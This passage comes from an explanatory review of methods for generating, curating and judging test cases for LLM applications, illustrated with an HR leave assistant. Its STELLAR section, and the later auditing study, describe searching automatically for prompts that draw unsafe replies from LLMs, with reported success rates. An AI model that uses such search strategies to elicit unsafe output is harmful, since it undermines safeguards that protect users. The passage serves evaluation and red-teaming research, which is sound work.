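| Novice, no background, severe spelling mistakes | "how mutch notise do i giv for parentel leav" |

In *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*, Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) measured how much these settings help. Using the same LLM throughout, they generated 2,019 questions from 147 scientific articles on coronaviruses and related topics with each of DataMorgana, two other generators and a single fixed prompt. With the fixed prompt, 92% of questions contained a four-word sequence that also occurred in another question. The share was 61% and 64% with the other generators and 37% with DataMorgana,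 which was about the same as for questions that biomedical experts had written on the same articles.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the question types. Removing them raised the figure to 91%, while removing the user types raised it only to 40%. DataMorgana's questions were still more alike in meaning than the experts'. Filice and colleagues left a proper study of the reference answers for later, so these results show how varied the questions are, but not whether the tests are correct.

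The institute then used DataMorgana to write the questions for a competition, which Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) describe in *SIGIR 2025*. Twenty-five teams built RAG systems over the same 15 million web documents with the same small LLM, and each had two hours to answer 500 new questions. On a scale from −1 to 2, the teams' correctness scores ranged from 0.38 to 1.23. Without retrieval, the LLM scored 0.34 in one session and 0.31 in the other. The generated questions therefore required retrieval and separated good systems from poor ones. When people graded the 13 leading teams on a shared set of 105 questions, their top four teams were the same as the LLM judge's.

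The competition also scored faithfulness, from −1 to 1. One team came sixth of twelve for correctness in its session but scored −0.91 for faithfulness. The team had heavily shortened the retrieved passages before giving them to the model, so they no longer supported the model's answers.

Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) later published 895 of the questions as a dataset, *LiveRAG*, and analysed which ones the teams had found hard. Questions that needed two documents were harder than those that needed one. Questions worded like their source were easier than reworded ones, and experts' questions were slightly easier than novices', probably because experts use terms that help the retriever. Most differences between types were not statistically significant, but the results for wording and expertise fit the idea that copied wording makes a test easier.

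Teams also relied on generated questions when designing their systems. *RAGtifier* (2025) describes how one team compared two search indexes on 500 questions it had generated with DataMorgana. The team chose the index that matches meaning because it was faster and found the source documents more often than the index that matches words. Questions that copied wording from the documents would have favoured the word-matching index, so copied wording probably does not explain this choice.

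The evidence links list only the documents that the generator used. *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) points out that DataMorgana supplies at most two judged passages per question, and that an established dataset with labels for many candidate documents measures retrieval more reliably. If an HR web page also states the eight-week rule, a retriever that fetches that page instead of the handbook gets no credit. The reference answers have the same problem, since another document may contain a better answer or contradict the reference. To reduce this problem, Carmel and colleagues removed problematic questions by hand. A company that leaves old versions of its policies in the index would need to do the same.

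### Hard passages, missing answers and real documents

Varied questions can still be easy. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) combines three strategies in a question generator to try to expose more failures. The generator picks the passages that are hardest to read by a standard readability formula, writes questions the document does not answer, and then covers sections that no other question has used. The baseline generated questions from the same documents without any of these strategies.

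Each method generated 50 questions for each of 60 PDFs. The researchers ran the questions on eight LLMs, pairing each in turn with three embedding models for retrieval, which gave 72,000 results per method.

| Models | Failure rate, RAG-TESTER | Failure rate, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Four OpenAI models | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.8% | 58.7% |
| Three other open models | 31.3% | 29.2% |
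| All eight | 30.0% | 28.2% |

RAG-TESTER found 6.6% more failures than the baseline (21,633 against 20,293). It found about 25% more on the OpenAI models but fewer on Llama 3.2. Maiztegui and colleagues attribute the reversal to Llama's general weakness, since almost any question can make it fail. This explains why the baseline's failure rate was high, but not why RAG-TESTER's was lower. RAG-TESTER's rate may have been lower because a weak model often replies that it has insufficient information, which is the correct reply to RAG-TESTER's unanswerable questions. The baseline had no such questions and so could not test abstention at all, which is a more important difference than the 6.6%.

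The choice of documents had a much larger effect than the choice of questions. Half of the PDFs were real documents from the internet, and GPT-5 Nano wrote the other half. RAG-TESTER's failure rate was 37% on the real documents and 23% on the artificial ones. Unlike the artificial ones, real documents have irregular layouts, jargon and facts that depend on one another. A company that tests an assistant on its actual handbook already has the advantage of using real documents. The experiment was easier than real use in one respect, because the retriever searched only the PDF each test belonged to, rather than the whole collection.

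GPT-4.1 Nano, a small LLM, judged the replies, and some of the failures it reported were false alarms. Four larger LLMs rechecked 382 reported failures by majority vote, with people settling six unclear cases, and confirmed 81%. That sample combined failures from both methods, so the confirmed share for each method could differ. If it were 78% for RAG-TESTER and 83% for the baseline, both would have found about 16,850 real failures and RAG-TESTER's overall advantage would disappear.

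One published failure looks like a fault in the test. The system was asked for "the key financial figures" of conservation programmes in New Mexico. It gave two sums from one part of the document, but the reference answer contained two others. Both answers fit the question, which is clear only if you know which passage it was based on. A reviewer who sees the question next to that passage could easily miss the ambiguity.

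### Questions that need several documents

Some questions require facts from more than one document. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) presents a program, TRIAD, that generates such questions from the index the application already uses. TRIAD picks a document, retrieves similar ones, and has an LLM name a topic that connects them and write a question on it. The question may compare two things, such as the notice periods for parental leave and unpaid leave, or it may require the system to find one fact before it can look for the next, as in "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?"

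Another LLM checks the question, the answer, and whether any single document would be enough to answer the question. TRIAD revises a rejected question once and discards it if it fails again. Brehme and Jatowt ran TRIAD on the documents behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two established datasets of questions that need several documents. Of the 600 questions planned for each collection, 481 passed for HotpotQA and 478 for MuSiQue. In a manual check of 200 of the questions that passed, the reference answer was correct for 92% of the HotpotQA sample and 98% of the MuSiQue sample, but 9% and 15%, respectively, did not need several documents.

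TRIAD's method could favour particular retrievers. It uses the embedding model BGE to group similar documents, so a retriever that uses BGE or a model like it should find those documents easily. To check for this bias, Brehme and Jatowt compared seven RAG setups on the generated questions and on the datasets' own questions. Four of the setups differed only in the embedding model. The table shows recall, the share of relevant passages that appeared among the five retrieved.

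| Embedding model | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, generated | MuSiQue, original | MuSiQue, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Embedding-002 | 20% | 94% | 77% | 97% |
| Google Embedding-001 | 21% | 95% | 63% | 95% |
| BGE (used by TRIAD) | 19% | 91% | 54% | 93% |
| MiniLM | 2% | 18% | 11% | 25% |

The generated questions are far easier than the original ones for every retriever, but the four models rank in the same order on both sets, so BGE does not move to the top. Brehme and Jatowt conclude that the generated questions are suitable for comparing systems, which is reasonable for rankings.

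The size of the differences is less reliable. Embedding-002 beats BGE by 23 percentage points on the original MuSiQue questions but by only 4 on the generated ones. A company deciding whether to replace BGE might conclude from the generated tests that the change wasn't worth it. The gap may have shrunk because the questions are biased towards BGE or because all the better models score close to 100%. Generating a second set with a different embedding model would help to distinguish these explanations.

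TRIAD creates unanswerable cases by replacing the retriever's output with five irrelevant passages. This avoids having to prove that no document in the collection contains the answer. It also makes the test easy. Two of the three models tested declined to answer more than 99% of the time, and the third, GPT-5 nano, declined about 94%.

### Setting coverage goals in advance

A generator that picks documents at random will produce repeated questions about some topics and miss others. CoverSynth plans coverage before it writes questions. An LLM labels each passage with the concepts it contains, and the program links related concepts and divides them into groups. A scheduler then gives priority to documents with few questions so far and balances questions that need one passage with those that need a chain of two or three. It also spreads the questions over types of user and eight purposes, such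 as finding a deadline or checking whether a rule applies.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on five collections. They compared it with each benchmark's own questions where these existed, and otherwise with MiRAGE, another generator. To measure coverage, they divided each collection into clusters of related passages and counted the clusters that no question reached.

| Collection | Compared with | Clusters missed, CoverSynth | Clusters missed, comparison |
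|---|---|---|---|
| Company wiki pages | Benchmark's questions | 0% | 54% |
| IBM support notes | Benchmark's questions | 18% | 31% |
| Fictional company policies | Benchmark's questions | 2% | 57% |
| Law firm documents | MiRAGE | 0% | 59% |
| US federal regulations | MiRAGE | 0% | 44% |

The size of the test sets does not explain the gap, since for the company policies the benchmark has 685 questions and CoverSynth only 147. However, a single question is enough to reach a cluster. On the law firm documents, MiRAGE did better on a stricter measure, the share of documents in clusters with at least five questions (99% against 76%).

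The main comparison of difficulty used three simple retrievers and six agents (LLMs that can search repeatedly before choosing their evidence). On the company policies, all nine systems cited every required document for 91% of the human-written questions but 12% of the generated ones. On the IBM notes, the figures were 50% and 23%. The generated sets also separated small, medium and large Claude models better, showing a clear lead for the larger model in all 12 comparisons, while the human-written sets did so in four.

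However, the 12% figure overstates how hard the generated questions are to answer. On the company policies, 72 of the 100 answerable questions list more than one required document, while the human-written ones list a single passage. With one piece of evidence removed at a time, an LLM reader still answered correctly about half the time. Some systems may therefore have lost credit for leaving out a document that the answer didn't need. Some of these passages may still help a system find the answer, even if a reader who already has the final passage doesn't need them.

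Sharma and colleagues found that generated unanswerable questions were easier than human-written ones on the company policies, but about equally hard on the IBM notes. On the policies, nine agent configurations recognised missing evidence in 69% to 97% of cases when CoverSynth had edited the question, but in only 21% to 47% when people had written it. These results come from just 13 generated questions and 38 human-written ones. The human-written questions may be more subtle, or other documents in the collection may partly answer them. A developer who tests abstention only with edited questions could therefore overestimate how well an assistant handles real gaps in its documents.

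### One round of a search

All of these generators write their questions without using the system's replies. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses the replies to choose what to test next. Its method comes from evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of candidates by keeping the best and recombining them. The best candidates here are the tests that come closest to making the system fail.

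STELLAR describes each test as a list of features. Some set the content, some the style, and some add disturbances such as typos or missing words. For the leave assistant, four random tests might look like this, with a score of 1 for a good reply and 0 for a clear failure:

| Test | Topic | Contract | Style | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carry-over | Full-time | Formal | None | 0.9 |
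| B | Carry-over | Part-time | Neutral | None | 0.5 |
| C | Sick leave | Full-time | Slang | Many | 0.6 |
| D | Parental leave | Full-time | Neutral | None | 1.0 |

One round then goes as follows:

1. *Selection.* The program draws tests at random, compares them and keeps those with lower scores as parents. Suppose these are B and C.
2. *Crossover.* The parents exchange some features. One child might combine B's topic and contract with C's style and typos.
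3. *Mutation.* Each feature has a small chance of changing at random, so "many" typos might become "a few".
4. *Writing and running.* Rules remove combinations that make no sense. An LLM turns the features into a question, such as "yo im part time, how many hols can i cary over", and the program sends it to the assistant. If the assistant gives the full-time limit of five days, the test might score 0.2.
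5. *Survival.* The program saves every result, drops near-duplicate questions, and takes the most promising tests into the next round.

In the experiments, each round had 20 tests and each search lasted two or three hours. Afterwards, a fixed rule was used to determine which saved tests counted as failures.

The alternative is to cover the combinations systematically. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and Parejo, 2025) does this for safety tests by spreading unsafe prompts evenly over subject areas, writing styles and persuasion techniques. This works while the number of combinations is small. STELLAR's navigation study has 13 features with about 11.7 million combinations, and trying them all at five seconds per test would take almost two years.

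### What the search found

In the safety study, Sorokin and colleagues sent malicious requests to six LLMs, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-Chat and the much smaller Mistral 7B. They compared STELLAR with random testing, ASTRAL, and a combinatorial method that covers interactions among four features at a time. STELLAR found the most failures on every model. The share of its tests that led to unsafe replies ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral, and its failure rate was on average 2.2 times that of the best alternative. ASTRAL beat the random and combinatorial methods on only two of the six models, so spreading tests evenly did little by itself to find failures.

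The navigation study tested two assistants that recommend places to drivers, an open version built on a public dataset of businesses and an industrial system from BMW. A typical request is for an Italian restaurant with a rating of at least 4. ASTRAL only works for safety tests, so the study compared STELLAR with the random and combinatorial methods. STELLAR's tests exposed failures about 2.5 times as often on average as those methods' tests, and STELLAR also found clearly more failures in the BMW system.

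A search that creates new questions from its most successful ones can keep finding the same fault in different wording. If the leave assistant confuses part-time and full-time limits, the program could produce hundreds of slangy, misspelled questions about part-time carry-over. STELLAR removes questions whose similarity to another exceeds 0.8, but it has no explicit goal of finding different faults. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues clustered the failing inputs from all methods and counted how many clusters each method reached.

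| System tested | STELLAR | Random | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, safety | 82% | 92% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3, safety | 79% | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 93% | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-5-Chat, safety | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| BMW navigation system | 99% | 96% | – |

On four of the six models in the safety study, random testing found fewer failures but reached more clusters. Sorokin and colleagues reply that failures are easy to find on weak models, and that STELLAR leads on the strongest one, where variety is harder to achieve, though that lead is only two points. For a weak system, a developer might do better to start with random tests and use the search once failures become rare.

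### When the search learns from its judge

Search also depends on the judge more than other methods do. Suppose the leave assistant answers slangy questions correctly but informally, and the judge marks informal replies down. In a random suite, the number of false alarms depends only on how many questions are slangy. A search guided by low scores would generate more slangy questions, so the share of false alarms would grow each round.

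STELLAR used GPT-4o mini as its judge in both studies. The judge's F1 against human labels was 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. For the safety tests, Sorokin and colleagues used one prompt to score replies during the search and another to decide on failures afterwards. This may catch some errors, but both prompts went to the same model, so any consistent bias in that model would remain. The navigation study has a better safeguard because code compares the recommended place with the request on features such as price and rating, so part of the score does not depend on an LLM's assessment of the reply.

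The other part of the navigation score gives a weight of 0.55 to relevance, 0.30 to brevity and 0.15 to whether the reply offers a next step. A score below 0.75 counts as a failure. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly relevant reply that offers a next step but is wordy enough to get 0 for brevity scores 0.70 and fails. BMW's experts helped choose the weights, and drivers may well need short replies, but the failure count combines wordy replies with wrong destinations.

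Sorokin and colleagues therefore grouped the BMW system's failures by its replies and examined samples from each group by hand. They identified nine types, including wrong ratings, empty replies, and failures to find places that existed. In one type, altered wording made the system switch from English to German. STELLAR accounted for 91% of the failures in which the call to the system broke down, its largest share of any type. If a failed call receives a low score, the search may have generated new tests from these even when their wording had nothing to do with the breakdown.

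A BMW testing expert with seven years' experience considered all nine types of failure realistic. Two were new to him: misreading a distorted word as part of a place's name, and showing the driver internal technical text. The simpler random and combinatorial methods found 17% of the misread names and 40% of the technical-text failures, so BMW could have discovered both faults without STELLAR, though with fewer examples of each. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that STELLAR is especially good at finding such uncommon failures, but the 60% of technical-text failures it found was one of its lower shares among the nine types.

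## Studies of people writing and curating tests

Since 2020, researchers have studied how people write and select tests. Most of the models in their experiments are now obsolete, so the failure counts are out of date. The ways people search, judge and overlook things have probably changed less.

### Curating six generated cases

A curator who receives a batch of generated cases has six things to do:

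1. Remove duplicates.
2. Check that each case is valid, meaning that the policy settles what a good reply is, and realistic, meaning that an employee might ask it.
3. Correct the expected behaviour where it is wrong.
4. Assign a property and a severity.
5. Decide whether the case belongs in the suite.
6. Ask what is missing.

To rate severity, the curator can use the five-point scale from Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList studies, where 1 means not a bug, 2 a minor bug, 3 a bug worth investigating and fixing, 4 a bug that may make the model unfit for production, and 5 a bug that no model in production should have. Participants in those studies rated failures they had already seen, but a curator can also use the scale to estimate how bad a failure would be before seeing it.

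Suppose an LLM has read the handbook and produced these cases:

| | Question | Expected behaviour, as generated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "My manager refused my bereavement leave. Can she do that?" | Explains that bereavement leave does not need a manager's approval | Keep |
| B | "I'm full-time. How many days can I carry over?" | Five days | Keep |
| C | "What's the carry-over limit for full-time staff?" | Five days | Merge with B |
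| D | "I work three days a week. How many days can I carry over?" | Five days | Correct to three |
| E | "What is the most important rule about parental leave?" | It starts after twelve months' service | Reject |
| F | "Can I take bereavement leave for my partner's aunt?" | Yes | Ask HR |

Case A is valid, and an upset employee might well ask it. The curator files it under correct answers with a severity of 4, because a wrong reply could make someone miss a funeral.

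B and C test the same fact, so keeping both as separate cases would count one fault twice. The curator can delete C or turn the pair into a stability test that requires the same number both times.

D's question is good, but its expected answer is wrong because the LLM copied the full-time limit. Without the correction, the test would fail a correct assistant and pass a wrong one. An employee who plans around five days and has three would lose two days' leave, so the curator gives D a 3. B is still worth keeping because an assistant that told everyone "three days" would pass D, and only a full-time case would catch the error.

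An employee could ask E, but a reply about the eight weeks' notice would be as good as one about length of service, so failing the reply about notice would be a false alarm.

Case F is awkward because the handbook may grant leave for "close family" without defining the term. If so, HR has to decide the answer, since neither the LLM nor the curator can, and the case has exposed a gap in the policy before anyone has run the test.

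The last step is the easiest to skip, because nothing on the screen prompts the curator to do it. All six questions ask for information about the employee's own leave. None tests whether the assistant declines to answer questions about sabbaticals, protects a colleague's sick-leave record or avoids filing a request nobody made. The curator has to write those cases or ask the generator for them.

### A list of things to test

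Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment on whether CheckList's structure helps people write tests. They recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience of language software, eight from industry and ten from academia. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. A third worked unaided, a third received short descriptions of capabilities to test, such as negation, and a third received both the descriptions and the template tools.

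| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Notable bugs (severity 3 or more) | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of aids found almost three times as many notable bugs as people with none. The list of capabilities accounted for most of the gain, raising the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs on average, too small a difference to rely on with six people in each group. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without templates often had the right idea but tried too few variations to expose the fault. Even so, a company with little time should start by giving its testers a written list of properties, which takes almost no effort.

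The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, which could have inflated the counts. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore asked someone who had written no tests to rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical.

The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier. This was a harder setting because the product had many customers and the team already had its own benchmarks for problems such as negation. The team thought of about 30 tests and, with the researchers' help, implemented about 20. Some were new to the researchers, including tests for hashtags like "#IHateYou" and for complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as the absence of air conditioning. Although the team had tested the product for years, it found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them. There was no comparison session,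 so nobody can tell how many of these bugs five hours of ordinary testing would have found.

### Alternating suggestions and selection

CheckList's users still had to invent most of their tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave this work to an LLM and left the selection to a person. Their tool, AdaTest, works in a loop:

1. The tester opens a topic, such as negation, that contains a few example tests. The target system may pass all of them.
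2. The tool puts some of the examples, usually seven, into a prompt. It tends to place those closest to failing last, where they influence the LLM most. The LLM then writes many similar tests, typically between 25 and 150.
3. The tool runs the new tests on the target system and sorts them by how close each one came to failing.
4. The tester reads the top few, accepts those that are valid and on topic, and groups them into subtopics.
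5. The accepted tests become examples for the next round.

One tester used this loop on a sentiment classifier. The first test was "This is not good", which the classifier gave no chance of being positive. Over the next rounds, the tester accepted a sentence about pizza that scored 0.28 and then one about Thai escargot that scored 0.6. The loop ended at "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier called positive with 94% confidence.

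The loop resembles STELLAR's evolutionary search, except that a person steers it instead of rules and an LLM judge. The person is needed because the LLM's tests are often invalid, as Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge. If the highest-ranked suggestions are all invalid, the tester can discard them before they influence the next round.

The AdaTest paper reports that the tool makes people five to ten times as effective at finding bugs. The fivefold and tenfold figures come from separate experiments with different people and comparisons.

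Ten people with a background in machine learning had eight minutes per task to find failures in a given topic, starting from four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, not counting the invalid tests and near-duplicates that the researchers removed.

The tenfold gain comes from a study of 24 people with no technical background, who looked for acceptable political statements that a content-moderation model would classify as toxic. They all spent five minutes with a comparison interface, which showed the model's prediction as they typed, and then ten minutes with AdaTest, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave at least a fourfold gain.

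Both gains are large enough to be credible, but they are measured in failing tests per minute, and a suite needs tests that reveal different faults. Eight minutes may also favour a tool that makes suggestions immediately over one whose users must first build templates. A smaller trial gives some evidence on variety. A bilingual speaker looked for gender errors in a translation system for 20 minutes, divided between using AdaTest and typing sentences unaided. The unaided sentences combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, and revealed 4 errors. With AdaTest, the speaker found 32 errors, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

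Ribeiro and Lundberg also worked with a team whose model detected tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList and the same LLM that powered AdaTest. In an hour, two members found many unknown bugs, including some they thought they had fixed. For example, the model treated "John will wait for the decision" as a task. When one member retrained the model to recognise tasks in passive sentences, it began to classify plain facts as tasks, such as the news that a dean would attend an event. The next round of testing revealed this new fault, which rerunning only the tests for the original bug would have missed.

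### Asking for tests in plain language

AdaTest's users could steer the LLM only by choosing examples, and the LLM determined what counted as similar to them. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaTest++, which adds a box where testers can type requests to the LLM. It also adds a visible tree of topics, a "Not sure" label for doubtful cases, and fill-in-the-blank requests based on how six experts in algorithmic harm searched for failures.

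Six practitioners from a technology company then used the tool for 30 minutes each. Three tested a commercial sentiment classifier for bias about people's identity, and three tested a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3.

| Average per person | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Failing tests written by hand | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Passing tests saved | 24.0 | 21.3 |
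| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |

The LLM wrote about 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 63% of those for the bot. The failures covered 26 topics. Rastogi and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study does not show that plain-language requests find more failures than AdaTest's original method. The study is mainly useful for its observations of what the participants and the LLM each did.

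Participants usually came up with the first ideas for testing the bot. One noticed a child's maths textbook nearby and asked arithmetic questions, and another started with a question about restaurants in Seattle. Later, the LLM's suggestions surprised them. One participant was looking for something else when they saw the bot repeat a question as its answer, and they created a new topic for that fault. Participants then formed theories and asked the LLM for tests of them. One suspected that the bot would invent proofs, so they requested questions demanding proof of some statements known to be true and others known to be false.

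A curator of the leave assistant could work the same way. After seeing the assistant give a part-time employee the full-time carry-over limit, the curator might ask for questions that mention working hours without using the word "part-time".

The participants were less good at looking for evidence against their theories. One requested sentences showing bias against Mormons but did not request unbiased sentences about them, which would have shown whether merely mentioning the group caused the error. Two others, who suspected that the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic, did not save the questions it got right. Leaving out such cases makes a fault look more general than it is and removes tests that could reveal a later regression.

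### Standards that change during grading

Participants testing the question-answering bot used the "Not sure" label for cases where the specification was unclear. One applied it when the bot named the Alps as the most popular place for a skiing holiday. Yet the reported failures include the bot's reply that the best band was "probably Radiohead". Both replies state one defensible view, and it was unclear from the instructions whether that was acceptable. Similarly, some practitioners in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) who test LLM-powered software found it hard to tell whether an output was incorrect or merely unexpected.

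Grading more examples does not necessarily resolve such doubts, because it can also change the grader's standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this change while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks. An LLM proposes criteria, which the user can edit. For each criterion, the LLM writes several versions of a check, as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad. EvalGen then selects the version of each check that best matches the user's marks.

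Nine practitioners used it on a system that extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. For instance, two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one participant, who was unsure how to treat hashtags.

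Drift can improve a standard or weaken it. Suppose the expected behaviour for a parental-leave question is "gives the entitlement of sixteen weeks". The curator improves the test by adding the condition of twelve months' service after seeing a reply that gives the figure without it. But if most replies omit the condition and the curator concludes that it must not matter, the curator has weakened the test to fit the assistant's fault. The change to "most" in the proper-noun criterion could be an improvement or a weakening, depending on what the output was for.

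Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading outputs, which seems to conflict with IMDA's advice to set thresholds before running tests. A company can reconcile the two by letting the criteria change on a trial batch, then fixing them, regrading the earlier cases and setting the threshold before the official run. It should also record the reason for any later change, since Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely.

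The experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) also revised their criteria for a chatbot after reading its outputs, and they disagreed with some of the LLM judge's rankings. But they made only minor edits because they couldn't immediately see how a change would affect the judge's scores. A curator therefore needs a quick way to rerun the judge on cases people have already graded.

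*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a later tool based on the same idea that criteria should come from outputs. The paper adds that a tester using a numerical scale also needs rules that separate one score from the next and cover every input, including edge cases.

Participants were divided on whether EvalGen's checks matched their grades, with ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and an average of 3.8. One reason was that people could word a criterion the same way but mean different things by it. Two participants had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the system to ignore "#Nike" altogether and the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second.

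Shankar and colleagues separately compared EvalGen with SPADE, which chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. This supports letting people choose the criteria, although the researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves. Each set of checks also wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. EvalGen therefore flagged about 36 bad outputs and 20 good ones, so someone would still have to read the results.

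### What testers overlook

The unaided participants in the CheckList experiment tested only about three capabilities each. AdaTest could narrow testing further, because its loop concentrates on areas close to known failures. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Weaver, a tool for widening the search before anyone writes a test.

In Weaver, the tester types a starting concept, such as "climate change". An LLM lists related concepts by answering 25 standard kinds of question about it, such as what types exist or what motivates it. Weaver first recommends ten concepts that are relevant to the starting concept but differ widely from each other in meaning, and the tester can expand any of them into another list.

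Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, classified people's positions on feminism and climate change. They spent 30 minutes on each topic, one with Weaver and one without, and had AdaTest's suggestions both times. With Weaver, they identified 58% more concepts worth testing, and these spanned 48% more clusters of related ideas. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered.

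Participants found about 11 failing tests with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect a longer session to favour Weaver, because people without it would run out of ideas, but they did not run one. The count of concepts may also overstate the tool's benefit, since selecting a suggestion takes less effort than thinking of a concept. Still, a wider list is useful for a suite even if it produces no extra failures that day, because nobody will test an area that isn't on the list.

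Participants who used Weaver rarely explored some subjects that others had thought of on their own, such as science and technology careers. Yang and colleagues suspect that the suggestions anchored them, meaning that they stayed close to the first ideas they saw.

For these widely discussed subjects, the LLM's lists contained 87% and 91% of the concepts that people working without Weaver had identified. An LLM is unlikely to do as well on a company's private rules. Even in a general field, it needed direction from someone who knew the product. A practitioner building a tool to explain unfamiliar code found the first suggestions too generic. They became useful once the practitioner specified that the tool was for novice programmers working on data visualisation, a goal the practitioner had not stated explicitly before.

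### Assistance with the verdict as well as the test

More recent tools also help people judge the replies. In the largest of these studies, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested conversational shopping assistants with and without the help of AI agents. One agent proposed ways to provoke a failure, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report, but the person made the final decisions.

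With the agents, the average success rate of attempts to provoke a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a broader range of attacks. The benefit of suggestions therefore isn't limited to the old models in the AdaTest experiments. But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change.

Park and colleagues left the verdict to people because whether a reply is a failure can depend on context, which in a marketplace includes an item's condition and the platform's policy. If a person approves whatever the agent flags, the verdict is recorded as human but involves little human judgement. Curators could guard against this by recording their own verdict before seeing the agent's. None of these studies tested that order, but it would at least show how often curator and agent disagree.

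*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) presents a system that proposes inputs for which an application's prompt is ambiguous and runs the application on them. When a reply is wrong, the user writes a short explanation of why. The system then generates similar cases for the user to label, adds them to the test set and helps revise the prompt. In a controlled study with 16 people, the system led to larger test sets and more specific prompts than a baseline tool did.

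Having to state a reason makes it harder to accept a suggestion without thinking, and the neighbouring cases test whether the reason holds beyond one example. But people then use the same cases both to revise the prompt and to measure it. If HR rewrites the leave assistant's instructions until 40 cases pass, those passes are weak evidence that the assistant will handle a new case correctly. The company should reserve some cases for measurement only.

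Five participants in a study of *Vipera* (2025), a tool for testing image generators, thought the LLM's suggestions might become repetitive or stop making sense over time.

### People's judgement and people's time

The best evidence that testers need to know the users comes from the AdaTest experiment on political statements. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked each participant to write some tests from their own political perspective and some from the other side's. Additional raters then judged the tests written for their own side. They accepted statements by people from that side about twice as often as statements by people imitating it. A developer or an LLM may have the same problem when imagining what a night-shift nurse would ask about leave.

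People also know rules that were never written into the specification. Practitioners interviewed by Lee and Kahng had clients with their own rules, such as not mentioning a competitor's products. The 15 software testers interviewed by Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) in *Software Testing with Large Language Models* insisted on human oversight. However, those interviews were about software testing in general, and they recorded opinions rather than measuring whether oversight helps.

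The second severity rating in the CheckList study is encouraging, but it came from one person and agreed only in total, so the ratings may still differ on particular bugs. The case for using people is weakest on spotting what is missing. Unaided testers covered few capabilities and kept returning to familiar subjects, and both a written list and an LLM's suggestions helped them. The curator could therefore write down what to test from memory first, then consult the list of properties, and only then ask an LLM for more, to keep ideas that anchoring might otherwise suppress.

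The time this work takes depends on the size of the suite. Participants in the AdaTest++ study saved about 1.7 tests per minute. At that rate, a suite of 200 cases would take about two hours, and one of 5,000 would take about 50. Checking answers against a handbook would be slower, perhaps by several times. Even so, people are a serious bottleneck only for a company that wants thousands of cases, and such a company could have people check all the severe cases and a sample of the rest.

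These estimates exclude the work of maintaining a suite, because the controlled sessions lasted from minutes to a few hours. Short sessions can reliably detect large differences in speed, especially when each person uses both tools. A small group can show that criteria drift exists, as it did when five of nine people changed their criteria, but that result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 21% to 86% of similar practitioners.

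The participants in the controlled studies were also not responsible for the systems they tested. They did not have to explain a false alarm to a colleague, update 50 reference answers after a policy change or decide which old cases to retire. To find out whether careful curation is worth the time, researchers would need to maintain a curated and an uncurated suite for the same application over several months. They could then compare how many distinct faults each suite caught before users did and how many hours each took.

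## Human checks of generated tests and automatic judges

When a generated test fails, the fault may be in the assistant, the question, the reference answer or the verdict, and someone has to read the case to find out which. Cho and colleagues read nearly a thousand failures in their study of metamorphic testing and found that about 38% were false alarms.

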